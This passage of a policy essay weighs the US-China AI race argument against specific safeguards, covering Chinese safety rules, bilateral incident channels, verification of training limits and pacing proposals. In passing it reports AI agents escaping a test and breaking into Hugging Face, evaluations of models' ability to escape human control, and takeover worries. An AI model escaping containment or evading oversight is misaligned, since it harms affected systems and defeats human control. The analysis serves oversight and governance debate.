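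A technical standard from February 2024 explains how to do the security assessment. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers to a sample of them must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a sample of harmless ones.

The first group of risks on the list is political and includes calls to overthrow the socialist system. Most of the others concern matters such as discrimination, trade secrets, privacy and inaccurate answers. The standard's introduction tells developers to be careful with AI that could deceive people, copy itself or help make biological weapons, but none of the 31 risks covers these dangers. A chatbot that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen massacre but explains how to grow a dangerous virus could therefore pass.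 This fits the test results in the previous section, where Chinese models answered most of the biology questions they should have refused.

The Chinese government can already keep a chatbot off the market for its political content, and it could use the same powers for other purposes, such as blocking one for its knowledge of pathogens. Chinese companies had to pass these checks before launch while they narrowed the American lead from 14 months in May 2024 to between six and eight months in 2026. Testing before release did not stop them from catching up, though they might have gained faster without it.

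The registration rules have a large gap because they exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory can therefore train a model of any size and use it for its own research without registering it. Someone who fears recursive self-improvement would worry about this kind of use. California's SB 53 is stricter on this point because it covers internal use.

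Official guidance goes further than the binding rules. The first AI Safety Governance Framework, in 2024, warned that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people. Thorbecke (2026), in the Bloomberg column *The AI arms race has a new front*, says that version 3.0, released in September 2026, explicitly adds loss-of-control risks. These risks have now appeared in three successive versions, which suggests that officials take them seriously.

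Thorbecke also reports that Chinese officials have announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI. Such a law could close the gap on internal development or mostly repeat existing duties. The State Council listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025, so the announcement is weak evidence that a law is coming soon.

### What Chinese laboratories test and publish

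Chinese developers disclosed very little about safety until recently. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, in which only 3.6 percent, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. She doesn't say who did the analysis, and she implies rather than states that the models were Chinese.

She describes a change over the following weeks. Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model, with outside evaluations of frontier risks, which she says no major Chinese AI company had done before. DeepSeek commissioned outsiders to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights in stages. Alibaba added protections to its latest flagship and kept the more powerful version closed.

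These steps resemble what American developers do, and no Chinese law seems to have required them, but they still give little reason for trust. DeepSeek had released V4 Pro by April, so if its assessment is as recent as Thorbecke suggests, anyone could have been using the model for months before the assessment. Alibaba may have kept its best model closed to make money from it rather than for safety. Thorbecke also describes each step in only one sentence, which is not enough to tell how demanding the tests were. American labs also report on their own tests, but outsiders have had longer to find the weaknesses in those.

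Chinese companies may be matching American safeguards to some degree without any agreement. They sell to foreign customers who read system cards, and they hire researchers who follow American safety work. A Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University recently tested five leading open-weight models and found early signs of the abilities a model would need to escape control. If Chinese companies base their standards partly on published American practice, weaker American safeguards would lower those standards too.

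### Many regulators and few testers

The Chinese government could stop the release of an AI model more easily than the American government could, but it might not know which release to stop. Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin make this point in a Project Syndicate commentary published by the Slovenian newspaper Delo. Several agencies share authority over AI, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, the industry and science ministries, and the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency). Some of these agencies lack technical staff. Many of the best experts work at private research institutes, which can't demand access to a company's most advanced models or its internal logs.

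Lee and Hedlin report that the Chinese government has sent CAC and NDRC officials to laboratories in China to discuss possible limits on releasing the most advanced models. They don't say how they know, and Beijing doesn't appear to have announced any limits. If the report is right, the officials are considering limits that no American federal law provides for, and which would address the problem of permissive Chinese models. Beijing might want them for reasons other than safety, such as keeping its best technology from foreign competitors, but they would still prevent terrorists from getting the weights.

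Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, are preparing a scheme that would set more precise limits on releasing models. Green-zone models would be safe to publish in full. Developers would release yellow-zone models in stages and give vetted researchers controlled access, and they would hold red-zone models until a review was finished. The scheme is voluntary so far, and its value will depend on who classifies the models.

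The United States has a similar problem, and an official in Beijing could reasonably ask whether Washington is able to check its own companies. The Commerce Department's testing center has a budget of about $15 million a year, according to Lee and Hedlin, while its British counterpart has nearly $90 million, even though American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one.

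### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

The race argument assumes that China wants what American companies want, and many people who study China doubt this. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mainly about adoption. It sets targets of 70 percent penetration for AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, but no date for AGI. If Beijing mostly wants AI in factories and government offices, it has less reason to rush toward superintelligence while American laboratories slow down.

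Chinese companies are more ambitious than the plan. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that AGI is his goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a step toward superintelligence. Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie has discussed recursive self-improvement, though to argue that making it safe would take international cooperation. So some people in China do want to build superintelligence, even though the Chinese state has not organized a race to it.

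It is also hard to tell whether China is holding back by choice or because it lacks chips. A government whose companies can't get enough advanced chips might emphasize cheap models and wide adoption even if it would prefer another strategy. Beijing could change its priorities within months if chips became plentiful or if an American laboratory visibly automated its own research. The signs would probably include gathering scarce chips into one national project and ordering leading laboratories to stop publishing their work. Watching for these signs would give analysts a better basis for policy than assuming that China is already sprinting or that it never will.

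The United States has overestimated a rival's pace before. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap", and intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. By September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, the agencies estimated that it had between 10 and 25 launchers. The American arms buildup had largely been a response to a mistaken forecast. The episode shows how much a country can gain from checking a rival's actual progress, though it doesn't show that fears about China are exaggerated.

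### Slowing down as containment

Many Chinese commentators think American calls for a slowdown are meant to hold China back. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes the telecom analyst Ma Jihua as saying that American companies "want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong, a trade researcher, calls the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments have not given them an overwhelming lead.

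The suspicion has some basis. Amodei's September proposal came with demands for tighter chip controls and action against distillation, and he wanted democracies to slow down only as much as they could without losing their lead. A Chinese official could fairly describe this as an offer in which China stays behind. But Ma's prediction that no company will slow down was already partly wrong, because OpenAI had paused some of its training in August. Ma and Bessent also make the same complaint, that the other country's companies would keep going.

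The Global Times often takes a harder line than China's diplomats, and its choice of experts doesn't represent the government's position. The Foreign Ministry was vaguer. On September 14, its spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to the slowdown debate by criticizing "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and calling for open and inclusive development, according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026). He didn't offer to slow down. Two weeks later, he said that China was ready to keep talking to the United States about AI and wanted the United Nations at the center of global rules, according to *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (Xinhua, 2026).

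Chinese experts were more specific at a forum in Hong Kong in early December, after Amodei and Altman published new essays urging caution. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish report on the forum, quotes Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, as saying that development matters most. But he would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI strategy, suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reporting.

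Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated, said that recursive self-improvement had already begun, but he would still rather monitor models' behavior continuously than slow development. None of the three speaks for the government, but Gao and Xue are close enough to it that their views are worth taking seriously. They reject a general slowdown but accept several safeguards that American opponents of regulation say China would never adopt.

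China would probably refuse to match a general pause, at least now, but it might match rules on incident reporting, testing and containment. Chinese experts have mostly rejected a pause rather than these narrower rules, so Americans who cite Chinese attitudes as a reason to oppose the narrower rules are misapplying that refusal.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was useful as a shared principle, but it gave neither side a way to check that the other was complying.

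The talks lapsed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when the two governments agreed to a new round. They announced few details, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. He quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, who thinks talking would serve American security even if it produced nothing else, because Washington would learn where Chinese AI is succeeding and failing. China would learn about American AI in the same way, so her argument works best if American officials plan carefully what to reveal.

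China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that trade negotiators from the two countries then discussed AI during economic consultations before Xi's visit to Washington in September. After the summit, the governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold an AI dialogue in November. They also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement still used the term AI.

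On November 10, Bessent explained the purpose of the talks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the two governments were building direct channels so that either could promptly warn the other of serious AI incidents, as Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) reports. According to The Straits Times, he also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. American critics of regulation call this kind of testing a handicap.

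Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. China's official account said the two countries should communicate more, prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

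Also on November 20, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Neither government put this in a written statement after the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from Centrum.cz, raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. If approving the operation were enough, an officer could satisfy the agreement by spending a minute approving a machine's list of 100 targets.

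| Date | What came out of it | What it commits anyone to |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | An exchange of views | Nothing |
| November 2024, Lima | A shared statement on human control of nuclear weapons | A principle, with no means of checking |
| May 2026, Beijing | Agreement to hold new AI talks | Further talks |
| September 2026, Washington | An incident channel and an AI dialogue | Setting up both, with no published definition of an incident |
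| November 19, 2026, Shenzhen | A Chinese account that mentions human control | A general aim |
| November 20, 2026, remarks by Trump and Bessent | "Joint guardrails" and human involvement in military action | Nothing in writing |

It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a short Taiwanese report, said that both sides had confirmed it for November 27, but neither government appears to have published a result by early December. It is also unclear whether the September talks, led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, counted as the first meeting. UDN describes them as the first dialogue. But according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry on October 8 when the first meeting would be, and the spokeswoman referred him to the responsible department.

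The trade officials leading the talks, Bessent and He, have direct access to their presidents and already meet often. But they also negotiate over tariffs and soybeans, which leaves less time for AI safety, and either side might withhold cooperation on one issue to get its way on another. American chip restrictions already cause friction. The China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) welcomes the dialogue but accuses Washington of contradicting itself by proposing cooperation while limiting high-tech exports.

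Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15, which Trump says Xi will attend. Planned tariff cuts and the fate of the tariff truce are expected to come up there, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government seems to have announced a text on AI for the meeting. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow quoted by The Straits Times, thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thinks Trump feels free to approve talks because Trump is confident that the United States is ahead. On this view, a lead gives Washington room to negotiate, whereas proponents of the race argument treat a lead as a reason not to negotiate.

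Bessent drew a similar distinction when he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead, but that the understanding about military action had "nothing to do with competition". Since he accepts that one safeguard can be separate from competition, he needs a reason to think that others can't be.

### What an incident channel needs

An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If agents from an American laboratory escaped a test and broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Chinese officials might mistake the break-in for an American attack. A quick call identifying the agents and explaining how to block them would help, although the officials would still have to decide whether to believe it.

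The caller first has to know what happened, and in July OpenAI took about a week to find out. Lee and Hedlin point out that no federal law requires American developers to report safety incidents to the government. The voluntary accord that companies signed at the White House in September sets no reporting deadline. California's reports go to the state's emergency office, and the usual 15-day deadline is far too long in a crisis between nuclear powers.

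The existing agreement with China needs compulsory incident reports in order to work, so a domestic reporting rule would make the channel with China more useful. For this one safeguard, the agreement is a reason to adopt the rule, and opposing it on the grounds that China won't reciprocate would undermine the agreement.

The channel also works only if officials answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Officials are most likely to refuse calls when relations are worst, which is also when a mistake would be most dangerous. Regular exchanges about minor incidents might build a habit of answering that is harder to break. The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as an incident, which neither has defined in public.

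A government can use its own logs to check a report about an intrusion into its networks, but it can't check that the other side has reported everything. If a laboratory's agents misbehaved without affecting any outside systems, the laboratory could keep quiet, and its own government might not know either.

### Tests, chips and training runs

Test methods are easier to share. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Abiri proposes that the US-China dialogue next cover what developers must do before they release a system. The two governments could agree on how to test whether a model helps with a known pathogen or exceeds its authorized limits, and then each run the tests itself. They would need to share how to choose and score the test questions, but not the most dangerous questions themselves.

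Outside testing works well for checking safeguards on open-weight models. American testers already download and examine Chinese models, so they could see within days whether a promised protection existed. Testing works less well for American models such as Claude and GPT-6 Astra, which Chinese testers can't download. It hardly works at all for models that a company uses only internally. A developer could also submit a safer version for testing than the one it actually uses.

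Agreements to limit training would be much harder to verify. Satellites can find large data centers from their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but they can't show what the chips inside are doing. A center that trains a frontier model looks much like one that runs video recommendations. Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to identify, because the model generates enormous numbers of answers during training, just as it does when serving customers.

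In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed checking the chips directly. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model weights it was working on, and the developer would keep a log of how it trained the model. Inspectors would then pick chips at random, check their records against the log, and repeat small parts of the training to confirm that the log was accurate. If a forbidden run used one chip in 200, inspectors who checked 600 chips would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one chip from that run (1 − 0.995^600 is about 0.95).

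That calculation assumes that the inspectors have a list of all the chips. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the state laws, would take about 32,000 Nvidia H100s three months, if each averaged 40 percent of its top speed. Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 is equivalent to 290,000 H100s, enough for nine such runs at once. Chips that report their location would help in the future, but nobody could list all the missing ones. Inspectors would also have to count the growing number of chips that China makes itself, and Beijing would have to let them into its factories to do so.

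Inspectors also create risks. Laboratories in both countries would be reluctant to admit the other's officials to buildings that hold their most valuable weights. Engineers might be able to build sealed devices that report only whether a rule has been broken, but both governments would have to trust the devices, and neither has agreed to try them. The Soviet Union resisted inspections on its territory for decades before accepting them in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which are easier to count than computations.

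Verification doesn't have to be perfect, however, if the leading country can detect cheating before it loses its lead. Suppose both countries agreed to pause training and China secretly continued. If the United States began with a seven-month lead and needed three months to detect the cheating and one more to restart, it would still be at least about three months ahead, assuming China progressed at its usual pace. The remaining lead would probably be larger, since Chinese developers would have no new American models to learn from.

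The insurance fails if detection takes a year or if recursive self-improvement lets the cheater advance several times faster than before. It also gives China little protection, because China starts behind and would fall further behind if the Americans cheated. Beijing would therefore want stronger guarantees than Washington, which may be another reason it has shown no interest in a pause.

The military understanding would be the hardest to verify. Checking whether a human approved a strike would require access to the procedures and software inside an army's most secret systems, and a change in settings can let the same weapon operate without human approval. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions, and he fears that commanders under pressure will rely on its recommendations. An army could then technically keep its promise of human approval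 even if its officers approved whatever the system recommended.

### Safeguards that need no inspectors

Verification matters when a country would gain by secretly breaking a rule, but with many safeguards it wouldn't. A developer that stops its AI agents from escaping protects its own business first, and a government that secures its laboratories against theft protects its own lead. Neither would want to drop these measures if it learned that the other country had cheated.

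China's behavior affects how much safety the world gets from measures like these, but not whether the United States should adopt them. The same reasoning applies to China. As Thorbecke observes, the Chinese Communist Party is obsessed with control, so it has little reason to tolerate machines that might escape its control, whatever the United States does.

A long pause in training is different, because the delay is large and a country that keeps training gains from the other's restraint. It is reasonable to ask for reciprocity and a way to detect cheating before agreeing to a pause. Limits on the most capable open-weight models fall in between. They work much better if China adopts them too, but anyone can see whether a Chinese company has published a model.

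## Applying the test to particular safeguards

The race argument can be tested against any particular safeguard by asking five questions:

1. How many days does the safeguard delay American developers?
2. What share of the American lead is that?
3. Does it protect the lead or expose it, for instance by making models harder or easier to copy?
4. What does it achieve if China does nothing?
5. Would China adopt it too, and could anyone check?

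The answer depends on the safeguard. A safeguard that takes two days is worth having if it works without China matching it. One that takes a year is worth having only if China cooperates or it reduces the risk of disaster by a very large amount. The cases below assume a six-month lead over China, which is the low end of the measured range and slightly favors the race argument.

### Reports, filters and outside tests

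The best argument for compulsory incident reports is that officials can't respond to events they don't know about. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations that its agents may have misbehaved toward them. No federal law required the company to tell the government too. The best argument against compulsory reports is that paperwork slows a whole organization more than its cost suggests. But even if the delay were five times the earlier estimate of up to four and a half days, it would use only about an eighth of the lead.

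Filters against biological misuse do even better on the test, since they cause a delay of about two days in a bad case and protect Americans whatever China does. The main objection is that the protection is temporary. 80,000 Hours expects China to have a model as good as Anthropic's Claude Mythos within months. A further objection applies to filters against hacking, which also turn away people who need the same help to defend networks. Giving vetted defenders more access partly solves this, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much harm the remaining refusals do.

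Outside evaluators can catch problems that a developer misses or would rather not see. If they test the model while training continues, the delay is between zero and two weeks. The race argument would be stronger against a rule that let a regulator hold a model indefinitely, so a testing law should set a deadline.

A better objection is that testing may achieve little. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports testing but notes that the major labs already test their models, and he doubts that anyone would have to act on the results. He also thinks a company could easily game a required risk report, and notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law and keeps a separate safety policy. These objections are reasons to write a stricter testing law, and they don't depend on competition with China.

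### Holding back a dangerous model

A developer that withholds a dangerous model keeps it from criminals and from Chinese labs that would train on its outputs. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that longer waits before release would probably preserve the true American lead and might widen it. If American labs held back their models for six extra months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of new material to learn from.

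A developer can lose much of its lead by holding back a model. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. That lead was presumably over other American companies more than Chinese ones, so a rule that applied to all American developers would spread the burden more fairly.

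Elon Musk said in September that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding new abilities gives up little of the national lead because research can continue, but for the same reason it does nothing to prevent accidents inside a company. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from a test rather than a product on sale.

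### A pause with a six-month lead

The race argument is strongest against a training pause that only the United States adopts. The amount of its lead the country would lose depends on what Chinese developers do during the pause, and the simplest assumption is that they keep their usual pace.

Chinese developers might instead slow down because they have less to copy. ChinaTalk roughly accepts the earlier estimate that following American work closes about half the gap between where China's own resources would leave it and the American frontier. If so, and if the frontier stands still while those resources keep growing, China will advance half as fast as the level it could reach on its own.

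| Length of pause | Lead afterward if Chinese developers keep their pace | Lead afterward if they slow by half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 5.5 months | 5.8 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 4.5 months |
| 9 months | China leads by 3 months | 1.5 months |

China catches up after six months under the first assumption and after a year under the second. The first assumption probably fits a short pause better and the second a long one, because Chinese labs could keep learning for a while from models that had already been released.

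If defenses against distillation hold, Chinese labs will depend less on American models, so an American pause will slow them less. But the American lead should also be longer when the pause begins. ChinaTalk reports that, according to Anthropic, early evidence suggests its new measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though the company expects attackers to find ways around them.

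Chris Brose, president of the defense technology company Anduril, gives the best argument against any pause. He says that if the Soviet Union pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could catch up by building more, but a country that falls behind in self-improving AI may never catch up. In *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) builds his case on this argument. If Brose is right, even the first column is too optimistic, because a Chinese lab that automated its research and doubled its pace would erase a six-month lead during a three-month pause.

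Parrack's figures are a partial reply. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. At that rate, the United States could make up a three-month lag in a little over three months. Brose could answer that being behind would slow American research, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

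The best argument for a pause is that the danger comes largely from the leading labs themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) does not want a pause, but he explains why extra time has become more useful. He says that models in 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control, but that they are now "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He worries that within six to 12 months a group of agents like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet. This is only a forecast, and his company sells AI. But if it is even roughly right, a three-month pause could be worth losing half the lead, provided that developers used the time for safety work.

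A pause by one company may not reduce the American lead over China at all. Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. If every American lab did the same, the lead would shrink by between an eighth and a quarter. But the others kept working, so the lead shrinks only if Anthropic would have had the best model, and then only to the lead held by the next American company.

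*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The rivals most likely to overtake a company that pauses are therefore American, and Congress could bind all of them without China's cooperation.

### Amodei's plan and the question of how much lead is enough

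Amodei calls his proposal "pacing", meaning that companies keep training models but slow down enough for safety work to keep up. It has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives an outside team, such as METR, continuing access like an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety promises, reports incidents and helps assess how models are trained as well as how they turn out. Amodei compares this to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to it at once, and Altman said OpenAI would too.
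- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help, because some agreements between competitors are legally risky.
- **Global agreement.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Kumari lists the options, which run from banning particular dangerous uses to limiting the speed of recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks a broad limit on AI progress would be much harder to get. He wants any deal either to have strong verification or to be narrow enough that a cheater would gain no decisive military advantage.

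He accepts that the race argument limits the second step. In the passage Qian quotes, pacing is "limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian countries, because Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow by more than that lead.

This limit leaves little room for the delay he wants. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the risk, but he puts the lead over China at rarely more than six to 12 months, so democracies would get a year at best even if they used all of it. Any further time would have to come from a longer lead, which he hopes to get through chip controls and better security, or from an agreement with Beijing. But his limit is too strict if Chinese labs slow down when American ones do, because a six-month lead could then survive a nine-month delay.

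On November 30, Amodei followed the plan with an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and asks instead for risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

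Researchers could keep using the previous model during a 90-day wait, so the wait could set them back by less than 90 days. They would lose about nine days of progress if the new model made research 10 percent faster, and 90 days if it doubled the speed of research. The rule would therefore cause little delay until recursive self-improvement takes off, which is when the rule would matter most for both safety and the race.

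Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown within days. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that he described it as a conspiracy that benefits China, while Chinese state media called it an American plan to contain China. These accusations are hard to reconcile. The most reasonable version of Trump's position is that a lead protects a country against surprises, including a mistake in measuring the lead, so a country shouldn't give it up on purpose. But keeping the whole lead can be too dangerous, and Trump has not said how much extra danger he would accept to keep every month of it.

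The plan also faces domestic obstacles. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, note that companies have not agreed whether pacing would limit abilities, compute or the share of resources spent on new systems. Leicht adds that nearly as much risk remains if a single major developer refuses to take part. Singer warns that methods for verifying compliance are still immature, though he thinks Beijing may change its mind if its own companies' models start to look dangerous.

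Qian objects that nobody says how large a lead would be enough, and this applies to Amodei as much as to his opponents. Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible", and people in Washington told Qian that they would be comfortable with pacing once the United States was further ahead. Unless someone specifies how large the lead must be, people can use "get ahead first" to justify postponing any safeguard indefinitely.

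One way to answer her is to set a minimum lead and calculate how long a delay it allows. Suppose the government decided to keep a lead of at least three months so that it had time to notice a Chinese breakthrough and respond. With a six-month lead, it could accept a three-month delay if Chinese developers kept their pace, or a six-month delay if they slowed by half. Three months may be the wrong minimum, but people could debate the number. An official who can't name any lead at which he would accept a safeguard is objecting to something other than the size of the lead.

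### Hegseth's order

Arbel and Tokson recount that Hegseth's remark about the risks of "imperfect alignment" came with an order to put AI into a range of military systems. He justified the order by saying that "speed wins". There is a good military case for speed. A ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, so navies already have defensive guns that can fire automatically. A drone that can identify its target without an operator can still hit it after the enemy jams the radio link. An army that uses a system early also discovers its flaws sooner.

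Speed is no advantage if the weapon is unreliable. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries mistook a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 for threats and shot them down, killing three airmen. Commanders stop trusting weapons that do this, and an enemy who learns how a system makes mistakes can cause them deliberately. Arbel and Tokson argue that racing produces brittle systems and pushes officers to hand over decisions they should supervise.

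"Imperfect alignment" also covers very different risks. An assistant that sometimes misreads a supply request is a nuisance, and Hegseth is probably right that the military should use it and fix it later. But a system that chooses the wrong target could kill allies or start a war.

The five questions work less well here because human control over weapons does not slow the training of frontier models. It delays action in combat by seconds, which matter a great deal when a missile is approaching but very little when officers are listing targets for the next day. A sensible rule would therefore allow automatic defense against incoming missiles and require real human judgment before most attacks.

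Human control of American weapons should not depend on China's promises. Trump and Xi's spoken understanding on human involvement is nearly impossible to verify. But commanders have their own reasons to want control of their weapons, and the Defense Department did not wait for China before issuing a 2012 directive that required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

### Promises that lapse if rivals don't match them

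Companies have built versions of the race argument into their own safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company planned to rewrite its safety rules, so the clause may change.

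Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped this promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to Amodei, leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart, so the new condition could exempt Anthropic from pausing most of the time, even if China had no AI industry.

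The defense of such clauses is that a company achieves little by holding back when a rival has already released something equally dangerous. This is often true for misuse, because a terrorist needs only one permissive model. The defense is much weaker for loss of control, because each careless lab is a separate source of accidents. If two labs each had an independent 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be almost 10 percent. A rival's carelessness therefore doesn't justify a company weakening the containment of its own agents.

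Anthropic's recent training delay did not depend on what its rivals did, which makes it better than the company's February policy suggested. But Tech Trenches, a blog critical of Anthropic, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or can check the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to resume. The blog also found that the documents Anthropic filed before selling shares list a delay of "more than a month" as a risk. The delay is probably real, because false statements in those filings could bring legal trouble.

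Embedded evaluators could settle such questions, but thezvi thinks companies have so far given them less access than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets.

### The six cases compared

In the table, M marks entries based mainly on measurement or direct observation, and J marks entries based on judgment. The two-day figure for filters combines a measured increase in compute with a pessimistic guess about how the developer would cover that increase.

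| Safeguard | Delay in days | Share of a six-month lead | Effect on the lead | Benefit if China does nothing | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reporting | 2 to 5 (J) | 1 to 3 percent (J) | Slight exposure through leaks (J) | Officials learn of incidents (J) | Plausible, but hard to know what the other side leaves out (J) |
| Biological and cyber protections | About 2 for weapons filters (M); unknown for cyber | About 1 percent for weapons filters (M) | Protects, if monitoring also catches distillation (J) | Attackers stay months behind the frontier (M) | Plausible (J); testers can check public models (M) |
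| Outside testing before release | 0 to 14 if training continues (J) | 0 to 8 percent (J) | Slight exposure through evaluators' access (J) | Finds faults in American models (J) | Plausible; easiest to check for open models (J) |
| Withholding a dangerous model | Near 0 for research (J) | Near 0 (J) | Protects (J) | Keeps new abilities from criminals for months (J) | Uncertain (J), but anyone can see a public release (M) |
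| Three-month pause by the United States alone | 45 to 90 (J) | 25 to 50 percent (J) | Exposes (J) | Gives American labs time for safety work (J) | Unlikely now, and hard to check (J) |
| Human control of military systems | None for models; seconds in combat (J) | None (J) | Little (J) | Fewer accidents with American weapons (J) | Spoken understanding only (M); nearly impossible to check (J) |

Most of the entries are judgments, but they would have to be badly wrong to change the order. Reporting would have to be at least ten times as burdensome as estimated to reduce the lead as much as a three-month pause would. The entry for the pause is the least certain because it depends on how Chinese developers would react to something that has never happened.

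### Arguing about the wrong safeguard

The most common misuse of the race argument is to oppose one safeguard by citing the drawbacks of another. For example, someone might oppose an incident-reporting bill by warning that China would overtake the United States during a nine-month halt. That may be correct, but the bill wouldn't require a halt.

Supporters of safeguards make the same mistake in reverse. They defend a pause by saying that safety adds only 1 or 2 percent to the cost of training a model, but that estimate is for tests, reports and audits. A three-month pause would delay developers about 20 times as long as those measures, and its supporters have to show that it would reduce the risk of disaster enough to justify the delay.

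Some people misapply evidence about China by citing Beijing's refusal to slow down as an argument against narrower rules. It is also a mistake to infer from Chinese interest in incident reporting that Beijing would accept inspectors in its data centers.

People also confuse the benefits of different safeguards. A campaigner may cite bioterrorism as a reason to pause training, although a pause leaves existing models on sale and does nothing to improve their filters. A company may answer fears about runaway agents by describing how well its chatbot refuses questions about viruses, but those refusals, though useful, address a different risk.
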